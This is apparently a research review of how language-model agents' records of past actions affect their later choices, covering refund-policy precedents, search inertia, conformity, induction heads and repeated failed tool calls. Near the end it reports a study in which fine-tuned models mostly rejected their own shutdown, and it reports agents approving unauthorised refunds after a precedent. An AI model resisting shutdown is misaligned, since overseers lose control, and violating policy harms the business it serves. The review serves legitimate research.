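The next decision is an approval 82 per cent of the time after an approval, but only 18 per cent of the time after a denial. After two approvals in a row, the chance of a third is 89 per cent. It rises only because each further approval makes it more certain that the agent is a lenient one. A reader could mistake the gap of 64 percentage points for strong self-consistency, and the rise for a habit that strengthens with use.

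The economist James Heckman analysed the same problem in employment histories. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. This is true state dependence if unemployment itself harmed their chances of finding work, and spurious state dependence if their chances were poor all along. In the shop, all of the dependence is spurious because it comes from the agents' stable dispositions.

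Studying one model at a time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because similar situations also produce similar actions. In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 play simple games and found that they tended to repeat actions. In the Atari game Phoenix, holding down the fire button fires only one shot, so an agent that keeps choosing "fire" hardly shoots at all. No model outscored a player that pressed buttons at random. But one frame of Phoenix looks much like the next, and most of the models ran at a setting that gives nearly the same output for the same input, so they might have kept pressing the button even without a record of earlier presses. *LMAct* also found that including the model's previous actions in the context mostly improved performance.

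Editing the history at random solves the problem. For each agent in the shop, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to record an approval or a denial, regardless of what the agent did, then runs the next decision. Lenient agents are now equally common among those with a recorded approval and those with a recorded denial, so both groups approve 50 per cent of claims and the gap disappears. If a recorded approval itself raised the approval rate by five points, the gap would be five points.

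With a language model, the experimenter can also run a history swap on each claim. But some edited histories will contain a decision the agent would almost never have made, and its next decision may be a reaction to how unusual that decision was.

### What a longer history does

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that agents treat their own earlier replies as examples to follow, a tendency they call conversational inertia. Their first evidence comes from attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. When a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it gave unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the history grew, the share of attention on the model's earlier replies rose steadily, while the share on user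 messages stayed about level.

The stripes also appeared in a maze task where the model's replies were diverse, so they may not be a sign of copying. They could also arise because an agent's replies often share a format, so that the tenth token of one may serve the same purpose as the tenth token of another. Wan and colleagues claim only that the pattern is associated with imitation of earlier replies.

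They also compared the actions a model chose at the same point in a task after reading the full history and after reading only the recent rounds. Because the situation was the same, any systematic difference between the choices must come from the history. In whole runs, too, longer histories went with worse results. Averaged over eight environments, including navigation, web tasks and games, Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. Llama 3.1 8B's score was also lower with the full history, by a similar amount, but GPT-4o mini's was only 1.4 points lower.

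However, this test cuts the history instead of swapping it. Cutting removes the agent's past actions and everything it learned from them, and also shortens the input. Any of these changes could alter the next choice.

The first remedy was to let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to the latest one. Compared with always keeping the last six rounds, this raised average scores by 4.0 points for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 5.1 for GPT-4o mini, and it reduced attention along the diagonal by 7 per cent. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds gave no further gain on average, which supports the view that agents benefited from losing the old text.

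As a second remedy, Wan and colleagues trained the model on cases where the long and short histories had led to different actions, teaching it to prefer the action chosen with the short history. They did not need to know which action was better. In Qwen3-8B, diagonal attention fell by 11 per cent with shorter histories and 14.5 per cent with full ones, and average scores rose by about two to five points. The drop was about 10 per cent larger than the drop in attention to earlier replies as a whole, so the training did more than reduce overall attention to those replies. In Llama, the same training changed average scores by less than a point.

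These results make inertia plausible as one cause of poor performance in long tasks, but scores and attention measure it only indirectly. A model that scores better after losing its history may have stopped repeating itself, or it may just perform better with less text to process.

### Staying with a search

The inertia-bias benchmark in *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the information fixed and varies whether the model appears to have taken the previous action. A research agent sees search results and must either open one of the pages or search again with a better query. In 245 cases, three human annotators agreed that the results were irrelevant, so the agent should search again. In another 209, they agreed that at least one page looked worth opening.

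In one condition, the context contained a search call in the model's own turn, followed by the results. In the other, the same results appeared as outside reference material, with no sign that the model had searched for them. Qwen3-max had written the queries in advance, so for every other model in the table, the experimenters had inserted the "own" search into its history.

| Model | Searched again when results were irrelevant: own search | Same, outside material | Opened a page when one looked useful: own search | Same, outside material |
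|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-max | 26% | 41% | 98% | 97% |

All six models were 14 to 39 percentage points worse at rejecting irrelevant results when the search appeared to be their own. When a model got a case right in one condition and wrong in the other, the error came in the "own search" condition 91.9 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that 18 surface features of the results, such as their number and length, could not predict which cases changed. A stable disposition can't explain the gap either, because each model saw the same results in both conditions.

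Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as a loss of objectivity about one's own actions. But the models also opened useful pages more often when the search was their own, so part of the effect is a greater readiness to open pages, good or bad. Signal-detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell good pages from bad ones. Applied to the figures in the table, its usual measure of that ability, on which 0 means guessing, is about 2.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both conditions. Ownership seems to have changed only how readily Claude opened a page. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the measure falls from about 2.1 with outside material to 1.6 with its own search, so its judgement seems to have become worse as well. (Both calculations treat every failure to search again as a decision to open a page.)

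The models searched again less often when the recorded search was their own. They stayed on a course of action rather than repeating the recorded action in the strict sense. This counts against a simple token-context effect, which would have made another search more likely because the search tool's name was in the context.

These results may reflect the stage each agent had reached rather than attachment to its own queries. An agent that has just searched usually opens a page next. An agent given outside results has not used its search tool yet, so a search is a natural first move. That difference alone would produce more searching and less page-opening with outside material, as in the table. To test this, an experimenter could give the model an earlier search of its own on another topic before showing it the outside results.

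Training may also narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this kind of decision, and it rejected irrelevant results at nearly the same rate in both conditions (67 and 69 per cent).

### Changing one past decision

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner test, a history swap, on small agents that work through a queue of ten requests. In the refund version, an agent may pay a large refund only if a manager has approved it, though the instructions don't state this rule. The third and seventh requests are both for large refunds. The third has a named manager's approval and the seventh has no approval, so the agent should pay the third and hold back the seventh.

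Tian and colleagues first compared this queue with one in which the third request was an ordinary refund. All 13 open-weight models they tested (models anyone can download and run) wrongly approved the seventh request more often after the large approved refund. The difference ranged from 0.3 to 47.5 percentage points across three kinds of task, measured at the settings that gave each model's largest effect. But the text of the third request also differed between the two queues, so the agents may have been responding to that text and not to their own decision about the request.

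The history swap removes that doubt. Tian and colleagues took runs in which the agent had approved the third refund and rewrote that one decision as a skip. They left everything else as it was, including the manager's approval, and ran the decision on the seventh request again. The effect of the edit is

δ = Pr(skip the 7th | record shows a skip at the 3rd) − Pr(skip the 7th | record shows an approval at the 3rd),

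averaged over the runs. They did the same with a question to the user in place of the skip. Since each run is compared with an edited copy of itself, lenient and strict agents cannot create a difference as they did in the shop.

In all seven models in the main swap test, the later decision moved towards the edited earlier decision, whether the edit was a skip or a question. Two further models also followed the skip. When the edit was a question, one of them showed no such effect, and the other followed its earlier action whether or not the two requests were alike. At least part of the repetition in these models is therefore true state dependence.

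The effect depended heavily on how similar the edited decision was to the seventh request. When Tian and colleagues made the same edit to a decision about an ordinary refund, the rate of skipping the seventh request changed only about a fifth as much. A general tendency to repeat the last kind of action would have produced similar changes in both cases.

An agent that follows precedent would likely behave this way. But a model could produce the same result from the text alone, by finding the most similar earlier passage and continuing as that passage did. Tian and colleagues leave open whether the agents respond to the shared rule or to the similar wording.

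Tian and colleagues also wrote the status of each item next to it, so that the agent could see directly whether it was allowed to act. This removed at least 87 per cent of the original effect in every model tested and worked better than restating the rule. Because it also gives the agent the answer, they use it to locate the error and do not offer it as a cure. The past decision seems to matter mainly when the agent has to work out whether the new request is permitted.

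An agent in that position might be treating its earlier approval of a large refund as evidence of a rule it hasn't been told. That would be poor evidence. The approval was correct because a manager had signed off, and the agent can still see that reason in its context, so it learns nothing more about what the shop allows from having approved the refund.

### Does repetition show commitment?

A committed agent would stay with a choice because it had made it. People often think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. They remember its good features more readily and assign bad features to the option they turned down.

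Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, tested language models for this bias. In a memory test, 17 models chose between pairs of options and then said which option each feature belonged to. Most were more accurate about the good features of the options they had chosen. But models in the GPT family also tended to assign bad features to the chosen option. This is hard to call favouritism, and may mean only that the chosen option stood out more in the context.

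In a second test, which did not depend on memory, one agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features. Another agent then read about the candidates and the decision and interpreted the neutral features. GPT-4o scored these interpretations from −5 (very unfavourable) to +5 (very favourable). Most of the 19 models described the chosen candidate's neutral features favourably or neutrally, and all 19 described the rejected candidate's unfavourably.

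The problem from the refund shop also applies here. A model that already prefers a candidate will tend to both choose it and describe it favorably, even if the choice doesn't affect the description. Zhuang and colleagues avoided this in a further comparison by changing only "was chosen" to "was chosen by you". The evaluating agent had not made the decision in either case.

| Wording | Chosen candidate | Rejected candidate | Gap |
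|---|---|---|---|
| "was chosen" | 2.30 | −1.6 | 3.9 |
| "was chosen by you" | 3.50 | −2.3 | 5.8 |

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the model's sense of being in control. The paper labels the spread of each score a standard error, but its test results make better sense if the spreads are standard deviations over 50 runs. If so, the gap's rise from 2.30 to 3.50 is probably too large to be chance. But about two-thirds of the larger gap was already there when the prompt did not say who had chosen. The agent may have assumed that whoever chose had good reasons. On the same kind of task, 284 people gave the candidates they had chosen an average score of 2.11 and those they had rejected an average of −2.17, a gap of 4.3.

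The two extra words seem to affect how a model describes a choice, but Zhuang and colleagues did not test whether the model would make the same choice again.

The best-known claim about commitment comes from *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o for an effect seen in people. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the essay's view, and move further if they felt free to refuse. Psychologists explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one another or with one's actions. In two preregistered studies, GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, and its attitude to him shifted in the direction of the essay. The shift was much larger when the model had an apparent choice about which essay to write.

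The design is stronger because the model's choice was only apparent. If the choice had been real, most of the positive essays would have come from runs in which the model was already inclined to be positive, and the dependence could again be spurious.

The basic shift could be an effect of the tokens in the model's context, so commitment isn't needed to explain it. The effect of choice is harder to explain that way. Lehr and colleagues describe the result as a functional analogue of a humanlike self, but note that it is unclear how closely the model's behaviour reflects the way people change their attitudes.

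The psychologist Daryl Bem offered a rival explanation of the human experiments in the 1960s. He argued that people partly infer their own attitudes from what they have done, much as an onlooker would. An onlooker learns little about someone's opinion of a politician from praise given under orders, but much more from praise given freely. On this account, choice strengthens the effect without any discomfort or loyalty to the essay. GPT-4o could have made the same inference from its context, where an essay written by choice is better evidence of its author's views than one written on instruction.

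## Whose record has more effect when both are tested?

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) separately tested how other agents' past choices and an agent's own past choices influenced 18 models. Other agents' choices had the larger effect in 13 models, and the agent's own had the larger effect in the other five. But the two records probably differed in length and content as well as in who had acted, so the count is weak evidence that agents imitate peers more than they stay consistent with themselves.

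### A game of sharing points

Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The program added each division to the logs of the agents involved, in lines such as "A7 (Blue team) gave you (Gold team) 4 of 10". Each agent then made test decisions in fresh calls, with its log in the context. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its groupmate minus the points it gave the other agent, so an even split scores 0 and giving all ten points to the groupmate scores 10.

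Earlier experiments of this kind required agents to give away all the points. In that version, the group names alone produced 6.2 points of favouritism in GPT-4.1-mini, and ten rounds of history added only 0.4. When Chen let agents keep points, the names alone produced 1.8 points and the history added 3.8. Chen attributes the small effect of history in the earlier version to a ceiling: agents who saw only the names already gave most of the points to their groupmate, so a record could add little. The comparisons that follow all use the version in which agents can keep points.

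In a live game, the agents' own choices determine what the log contains. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 live replies, so the logs that Astra agents read contained almost only even splits. Chen therefore wrote ten-round histories to replace the real logs. In one, each group favoured its own members; in another, everyone split evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group.

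All 18 models changed their behaviour with the script. Favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points after the even splits, and it was negative in every model when the agent's own group had favoured the other side. A fixed preference for one's own group can't produce that reversal. However, Claude Opus 5.5 showed signs of a disposition that limited how far it followed the record. It scored only 0.8 after reading that each group favoured itself, but −3.2 after reading that its group favoured the other, so it copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism.

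### The agent's own choices and everyone else's

Chen then split the first history, in which each group favoured itself, into two scripts, one with only the agent's own past allocations and one with only everyone else's. The test named the two candidates but did not show their groups, so the agent had to work out each candidate's group from the record.

The last column of the table comes from another script. Both groups still generally favoured their own members, but the groupmate in the test had given the agent only 0 to 2 points each time, while the outsider had given it 8 to 10.

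| Model | Own record only | Others' record only | Both records | Both, with a stingy groupmate and a generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.7 | −4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 7.1 | 7.6 | −7.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.8 | −8.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

Many of the differences between the first two columns of scores are small. Others' record scored higher in 13 models, but by less than 0.6 points in five of them. Chen's significance marks seem to compare the two records with each other. If so, others' record was reliably stronger in ten models, the agent's own was reliably stronger in five, and three showed no reliable difference. Chen also found that rewording the task could change the effect of a live history by about two points. Only five of the 18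 gaps are larger than that, and in one of them, for GPT-5.2, the agent's own record scored higher.

Chen concludes that group favouritism in these agents is conformity to the behaviour they have observed. The own-record scores don't fit this conclusion well, because in 14 of the 18 models, a record containing no other agent's choices still produced at least 4.5 points of favouritism. This could still be conformity, since the agent belongs to the group and its own past choices are a sample of what the group does. But an agent that was only staying consistent with itself would get the same score.

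### Longer records and gifts received

Chen does not print the scripts, but if they follow the pattern of the live logs, the record of other agents' actions was about twice as long as the agent's own. Chen reports about 30 events in each live log. Ten of these are the agent's own divisions, one per round. The other 20 or so are other agents' divisions in which it was one of the recipients, on average two per round.

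The length of the history probably matters little for GPT-5.6 Luna, because the effect of a live history was already close to its limit after two rounds. Length could matter for GPT-4.1, because the effect was still growing after ten rounds and others' record had an effect only half a point larger than that of the model's own.

The difference in content is more serious. Each of those 20 or so events in a live log records how many points somebody gave the agent. In a history where groups favour themselves, groupmates have given the agent more points than outsiders have. The agent could therefore favour its groupmates to repay them, without copying anyone. The record of its own allocations gives it nothing to repay. With such reciprocity, others' record would have a strong effect and the agent's own would have none, which is what GPT-6 Astra showed.

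Astra's behaviour in the script with the generous outsider fits reciprocity at least as well as it fits Chen's description of Astra as "a pure conformist". A conformist should still have favoured its groupmate, as most of the group did, but Astra gave the outsider 7.5 points more. Thirteen of the 18 models favoured the outsider in this test, four of the smallest favoured the stingy groupmate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the two about equally. Chen adds that an individual's reputation can override the group's norm, which is a reasonable explanation of all the results. But if agents respond to how particular individuals have treated them, Astra's score of 5.0 with others' record can be explained without a norm.

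Reciprocity explains much less in GPT-4.1-mini. Reversing how the two candidates had treated the agent lowered its favouritism only from 6.0 to 4.3.

The best evidence for something beyond personal repayment comes from a test in which Chen introduced two newcomers after the live game. They carried the group names but had never given anyone anything. History increased GPT-4.1-mini's favouritism towards the newcomer from its own group by 3.5 points, and most other models showed a similar effect. The agents may still have been repaying the group as a whole. The test used live logs, which mix the agent's own choices with everyone else's, so we can't tell whose choices produced the effect. It also doesn't help us understand Astra, whose live logs showed no favouritism to begin with.

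A source swap would avoid most of these problems by attributing the ten allocations in the agent's own record to a groupmate, with the same recipients and amounts. Both versions would then be equally long, and neither would contain a gift to the agent.

### Why equal effects do not show a single cause

GPT-5.6 Luna scored 8.2 with either record, as expected from a token-context effect, but two unrelated causes could also produce equal scores. Suppose a refund agent approves 30 more requests in every 100 after reading either its own earlier approvals or a manager's. The first increase could come from a tendency to stay consistent and the second from the manager's authority. To test this, an experimenter could tell the agent that the manager had no authority over refunds. If only the manager's record then lost its effect, the two increases had separate causes.

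Luna's results hint that others' record and its own affect it for different reasons. Its score went from 8.8 to −8.8 when the two candidates' treatment of the agent was reversed, so it responds very strongly to how others have treated it. Reciprocity may explain that effect. But Luna's own record presumably contained nothing about how others had treated it, yet that record still had an effect of 8.2 points.

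Luna was also near the top of the scale, scoring 8.8 out of 10 with both records together, which may have hidden a real difference between them.

The models that scored lower show more clearly how the two records combine. In Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the scores for each record alone add up to about 5.2, close to what each model scored with both records. In GPT-4.1-mini they add up to 9.3, but the model scored only 6.0 with both records, so their effects overlap. Perhaps the agent learns the same rule from either record, that groups in this game favour their own. Or it may have a separate reason to follow each record, and the second reason adds little once it has the first.

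### The same answer under a different name

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, came closer to a source swap, though only between different kinds of peer. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer, and varied who the peers were said to be. A model counted as conforming if it gave up the answer it had chosen alone for the peers' wrong one. Models conformed in 13.3 per cent of trials when the peers had no group labels.

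| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants or humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Models followed a Blue majority about four times as often as a Green one, although the wrong answers were the same under both labels. A token-context effect that ignores who acted therefore cannot explain the difference. Differences in reliability cannot explain it either, since the colours carried no information about who was likely to be right, and swapping them gave almost the same results. The wording may still have contributed, because the sentence that assigned the model to Group Blue made that name appear in its context one more time than the other group's. This might have linked the model's answer more closely to answers with the same label.

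Soffer and colleagues also added one peer who gave the correct answer. In classic experiments on people, a single ally like this greatly reduces conformity. But when the ally came from the other group, the models followed their own group's wrong answer more often than before, in 21.4 per cent of trials. Conformity hardly changed when the ally came from the same group as the majority. A model that only weighed the evidence should have moved towards the correct answer in both cases, or at least not away from it.

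These results come from models that had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues asked them to reason first, conformity without labels fell to 6.7 per cent. On average, models then followed their own group in 8.1 per cent of trials and the other group in 5.6 per cent, and neither figure differed reliably from the rate without labels. Small effects remained for the Blue and Green groups. An agent that reasons before it approves a refund may therefore be influenced much less by who approved the last one.

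Some labels affect conformity because they suggest how likely the source is to be right. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine friends, human experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was correct half the time. On a reading test, the models gave the same wrong answer as nine experts in 37 per cent of trials, and the same wrong answer as nine other language models in 16 per cent. On a test of moral judgement, the figures were 64 and 39 per cent. Friends had about the same effect as other models.

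Bajaj and Tiganj could also see how probable one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, considered each answer. Nine experts who were wrong on the reading test multiplied the odds of their answer by a factor of nearly 3,000 on average. Nine other models multiplied the odds by about 40, and nine friends by about 10. (These factors are converted from the logarithmic scale on which they report the shifts.)

This preference is better explained by the experts' stated expertise than by their being human. Experts usually do know more than friends, and because each question came in a separate prompt, a model could not discover that these experts were right only half the time. When one friend and one language model disagreed, the tested models rarely changed their original answers, but when they did, they more often moved towards the language model's answer. This is compatible with Soffer and colleagues' finding,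 since their human participants had no stated expertise either.

For the refund agent, changing the source from "you" to "the senior claims manager" would therefore change the apparent expertise as well as the author. None of these experiments on labels included the model's own earlier answers as a source.

### The agent's last move and its neighbours'

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put both records into the same prompt. Hundreds of agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player could cooperate or defect. If two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7 units. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything. Before each move, an agent read every neighbour's choice and earnings from the previous round, and then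 its own.

They measured how often agents cooperated for each combination of the agent's own last move and the share of its neighbours who had cooperated. The main model, a version of Llama 4, generally responded to its neighbours' behaviour, often more strongly than people had in the original human experiment. But on a fixed grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated, while people in the same position became more likely to.

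The agents here are responding to their peers without imitating them. An agent with cooperative neighbours earns more by defecting, whereas an agent whose neighbours all defect earns nothing either way. The agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings, so an agent could do the opposite of its neighbours because it understood the payoffs.

The effect of the agent's own last move is harder to isolate, because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues observed the moves without changing any of them. Lasting differences in character between agents can't explain much, since all the agents ran on the same model and each prompt covered only the previous round. But the prompt also included the agent's earnings, which depended on its own move. When two of an agent's four neighbours had cooperated, the prompt reported earnings of 14 units if the agent had cooperated too, and 20 if it had defected.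 An agent that seems consistent with its past move could therefore be reacting to the reward. The prompt also included the round number, and cooperation was more common in early rounds.

The neighbours' stated identity may have mattered here as well. The instructions described them as human, although they were other agents. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this description substantially affected behaviour.

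### Shared notes without names

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. Two of the agents each had half the information they needed for a joint answer. The instructions described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and did not mention other agents, and the entries did not show who wrote them.

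When two GPT-6 Astra agents shared a store for their notes, both reached the joint answer in 49 of 50 runs. When Abrahamsson and colleagues instead gave each agent a private store that looked exactly like the shared one, the two agents never both reached it. One agent's notes therefore influenced the other's answer, but the second agent took a result it needed from the notes rather than copying an action.

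The agents probably did not think of the notes as another agent's work. In the main study, 381 agents with half of a joint task read an entry by another agent. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that only 21 of them mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning, and none of Astra's 100 agents did. The agents also wrote notes about as often in a private store as in a shared one, as one would expect if they were writing for themselves.

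An observer who knows which agent wrote each entry can easily misinterpret such a log. Abrahamsson and colleagues counted a read as crossing between agents whenever another agent had written the current value. By this measure, GPT-5 nano's agents read one another's notes 76 times, across 17 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment. But in 61 of those reads, the agent had earlier saved a note under the same name, often something generic such as "calc" or "temp", and another agent had since overwritten it. Most of these agents were presumably looking for their own notes. If we count only reads of notes under names the reader had never used, the number of runs drops from 17 to 2.

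That problem was rare in the main version of the experiment, affecting only 18 of 615 such reads. In one run of that version, an agent worked out that the answer to its own task was 52 and saved it as "eighth_term". Another agent, working on a different sequence, then saved 77 under the same name. When the first agent read the entry, it could check the value and so didn't need to trust whoever had written it. It noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52.

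The same confusion could arise among refund agents that share a log. If two agents both save a note called "late_refund_decision", either one may treat the other's decision as its own and follow it. An analyst who could see the full log would call this imitation, but it would look like self-consistency from the agent's context alone.

### Who counts as the same agent?

The experiments so far have used "own" in several senses. In the search task by Zhang and colleagues, the agent's own action was a call in its turn of the conversation. In Chen's game, it was an entry in a log about the agent. The model read this entry in a fresh call and had not produced it. Soffer and colleagues asked about models of the same family. In the shared store, the peer was another copy of the same model.

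These differences affect what counts as imitation. This report treats another copy of the same model as a peer, but a model might distinguish between itself and its peers differently.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked five open-weight models about another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, running in a separate environment. The models called it "me" in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. Going by these answers, the record of even a copy this similar belongs to another agent.

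A little training changed those answers. Hao and Ho made five versions of each model, each trained on 1,200 short exchanges that defined "I" in a different way: as the model's parameters, its running process, its family of related models, its objective or its preferences. The exchanges contained no wishes or value judgements. Versions trained to identify with their parameters called the identical deployment "me" in 70 per cent of responses, compared with 0 per cent for those trained to identify with one running process. Versions trained to identify with their family did so in 39 per cent of responses, and their negative answers typically described both deployments as parts of one larger self.

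Hao and Ho found that the new definitions also changed whether the models would approve a plan to shut down their deployment and hand its work to a substitute. The versions that identified with their parameters approved 74 per cent of the time if the substitute was an identical copy and 18 per cent if it was an unrelated model. The untrained models showed no preference for the copy, approving 47 per cent of the time for the copy and 58 per cent for the unrelated model. The versions that identified with the running process rejected both substitutes in most responses, since their process would end either way.

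This makes it plausible that a model's idea of itself also determines whose record it treats as its own. A version that identifies with its parameters might follow a copy's refund decisions to stay consistent, while one that identifies with its running process might treat them as another agent's. In Hao and Ho's scenarios, however, the models only chose between labelled options in hypothetical situations and had no past decisions to follow. A model may also deny that a copy is "me" and still follow the copy's decisions exactly as it would follow its own.

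## How much of the effect comes from the text itself, whoever acted?

When the words of an action are already in a small language model's context, the model becomes much more likely to write them again, even right after the action has failed. In larger models that decide refund requests, the words alone seem to explain much less. Three recorded approvals have a large effect if the earlier cases closely resemble the new one, and a small effect otherwise. These experiments did not vary who was said to have acted, so we can't tell from them how much of the remaining effect is imitation.

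### How a model copies from its context

A language model predicts each token partly through attention heads, which let it draw on earlier tokens in the context. Some heads, called induction heads, continue a pattern that has occurred before. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) traces their discovery to a 2021 study by Nelson Elhage and colleagues of a two-layer toy model, and explains the two steps by which they work.

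Suppose a refund log contains the words "Verdict approve", and the model has just written "Verdict" for a new request. An early attention head has already recorded at each token in the log which token came before it. A later head, the induction head, uses this record to attend to "approve", the token that followed "Verdict", and makes "approve" more likely to come next. Neither step requires any information about who gave the earlier verdict.

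According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads appear abruptly early in training and that removing them eliminates most of a model's ability to learn from its context. In the same year, Jin Xu and colleagues found that the more often a sentence has appeared, the more likely a model is to write it again.

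Later experiments support a narrower version of Olsson's claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, two small models predicted invented sequences only at chance level, but a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) still did better than chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small models it covered. Switching off the strongest one reduced copying, but so did switching off another component in the same layer, often by as much or more. Copying also tends to involve many heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in standard models with 1.7 billion parameters.

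More important for records of actions, models can copy meanings as well as exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a second kind of head that copies the meaning of a whole word or name. When they switched off 32 of the heads that copy single tokens in Llama 2 7B, the model reworded a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. After the same treatment, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression that did the same thing. Switching off the meaning-copying heads mainly damaged translation and the matching of synonyms and antonyms. A log containing the words "money returned" could therefore make a refund more likely through copying, even if the word "refund" never appears in it.

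### A call that has just failed

Failed commands are useful for studying this effect because the recorded error gives the agent a good reason not to repeat them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each test used one call that was bound to fail, for example because it lacked a required argument. Gumaan measured the model's probability of writing that exact call twice, first before the attempt and then with the call and its error message in the context.

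The failed call became more likely after the attempt in all six models, by a factor of about 2.8 per token. Its share of the probability, compared with three alternative calls including the correct one, rose from 6 to 54 per cent on average. If the models had always written their most probable token, they would have produced the exact failed call in none of the cases before the attempt and in an average of 19 per cent after it. This last rate was 27 to 43 per cent for the three SmolLM2 models, 3 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B and zero for the other two.

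To separate the call from the verdict on it, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." If P is the probability of writing the failed call in a given context, the total effect has two parts:

log P(failure) − log P(no attempt) = [log P(neutral) − log P(no attempt)] + [log P(failure) − log P(neutral)].

The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the context, and the second is the effect of adding that it failed. They averaged about 14.5 and 2.8, so the call's presence accounted for about 83 per cent of the total. The second effect should have been negative, but Gumaan suggests that the error messages made the call more likely because they repeated the tool's name and the argument. When the models had to repair short Python programs instead, the error messages pushed them slightly away from the faulty code, but the code's presence had a far larger effect.

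Gumaan attributes the larger part to the "surface form" of the call. But the call appeared in the agent's own turn whether the reply was neutral or an error message, so a tendency to stay consistent with its own past actions would also have made the agent more likely to repeat it. The 83 per cent therefore combines the effect of the text itself with any effect of self-consistency. One control used "someone else's failure", but this was a different failed call in the same agent's history, so the actor did not change.

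Further tests on two of the models measured the effect of repeating the text of a failed call without the agent making a second call. Quoting the failed call in the error message raised the log-probability of repeating the call by 1.3 in SmolLM2-135M and made no detectable difference in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A second failed attempt raised it by 3.1 and 3.6, respectively. The same words therefore had more effect in the agent's turn than in an error message. Self-consistency could explain this difference, but so could induction heads, because in the agent's turn the call follows the same marker that will precede the agent's next action.

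Frequency mattered more than recency. A third failure raised the log-probability a little further, while moving the failed call back behind earlier successful steps lowered it by only 0.9, about a twentieth of the total effect in these models. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76 per cent of the effect across all six models, but the description left out exactly which call the agent had made, so this change removed information about the action as well as its wording.

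Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 tasks and make its own mistakes, always choosing its most probable token. With failed actions left in the context as usual, 31 per cent of them exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the program deleted each failed action from the context, the figure rose to 80 per cent, because the model received the same input as before. It had no record of the failure to copy, so those repeats come from a stable disposition.

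This result also limits the main finding. None of the models would have chosen the fixed calls in the first experiment before the attempt. When the mistakes were Qwen2.5's own, keeping the record seems to have made the model less likely to repeat them. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, and Gumaan tested none above 1.7 billion parameters, so the effect may be much smaller in the models that firms use as agents.

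### Changing only the recorded decisions

Researchers have disagreed about how much models use the answers in few-shot prompts, which give a few solved examples before the question. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random answers in the examples often made little difference to accuracy, while Jerry Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models can follow reversed answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues, who recount both findings in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (2026), tested a case in which the model also has written rules to apply.

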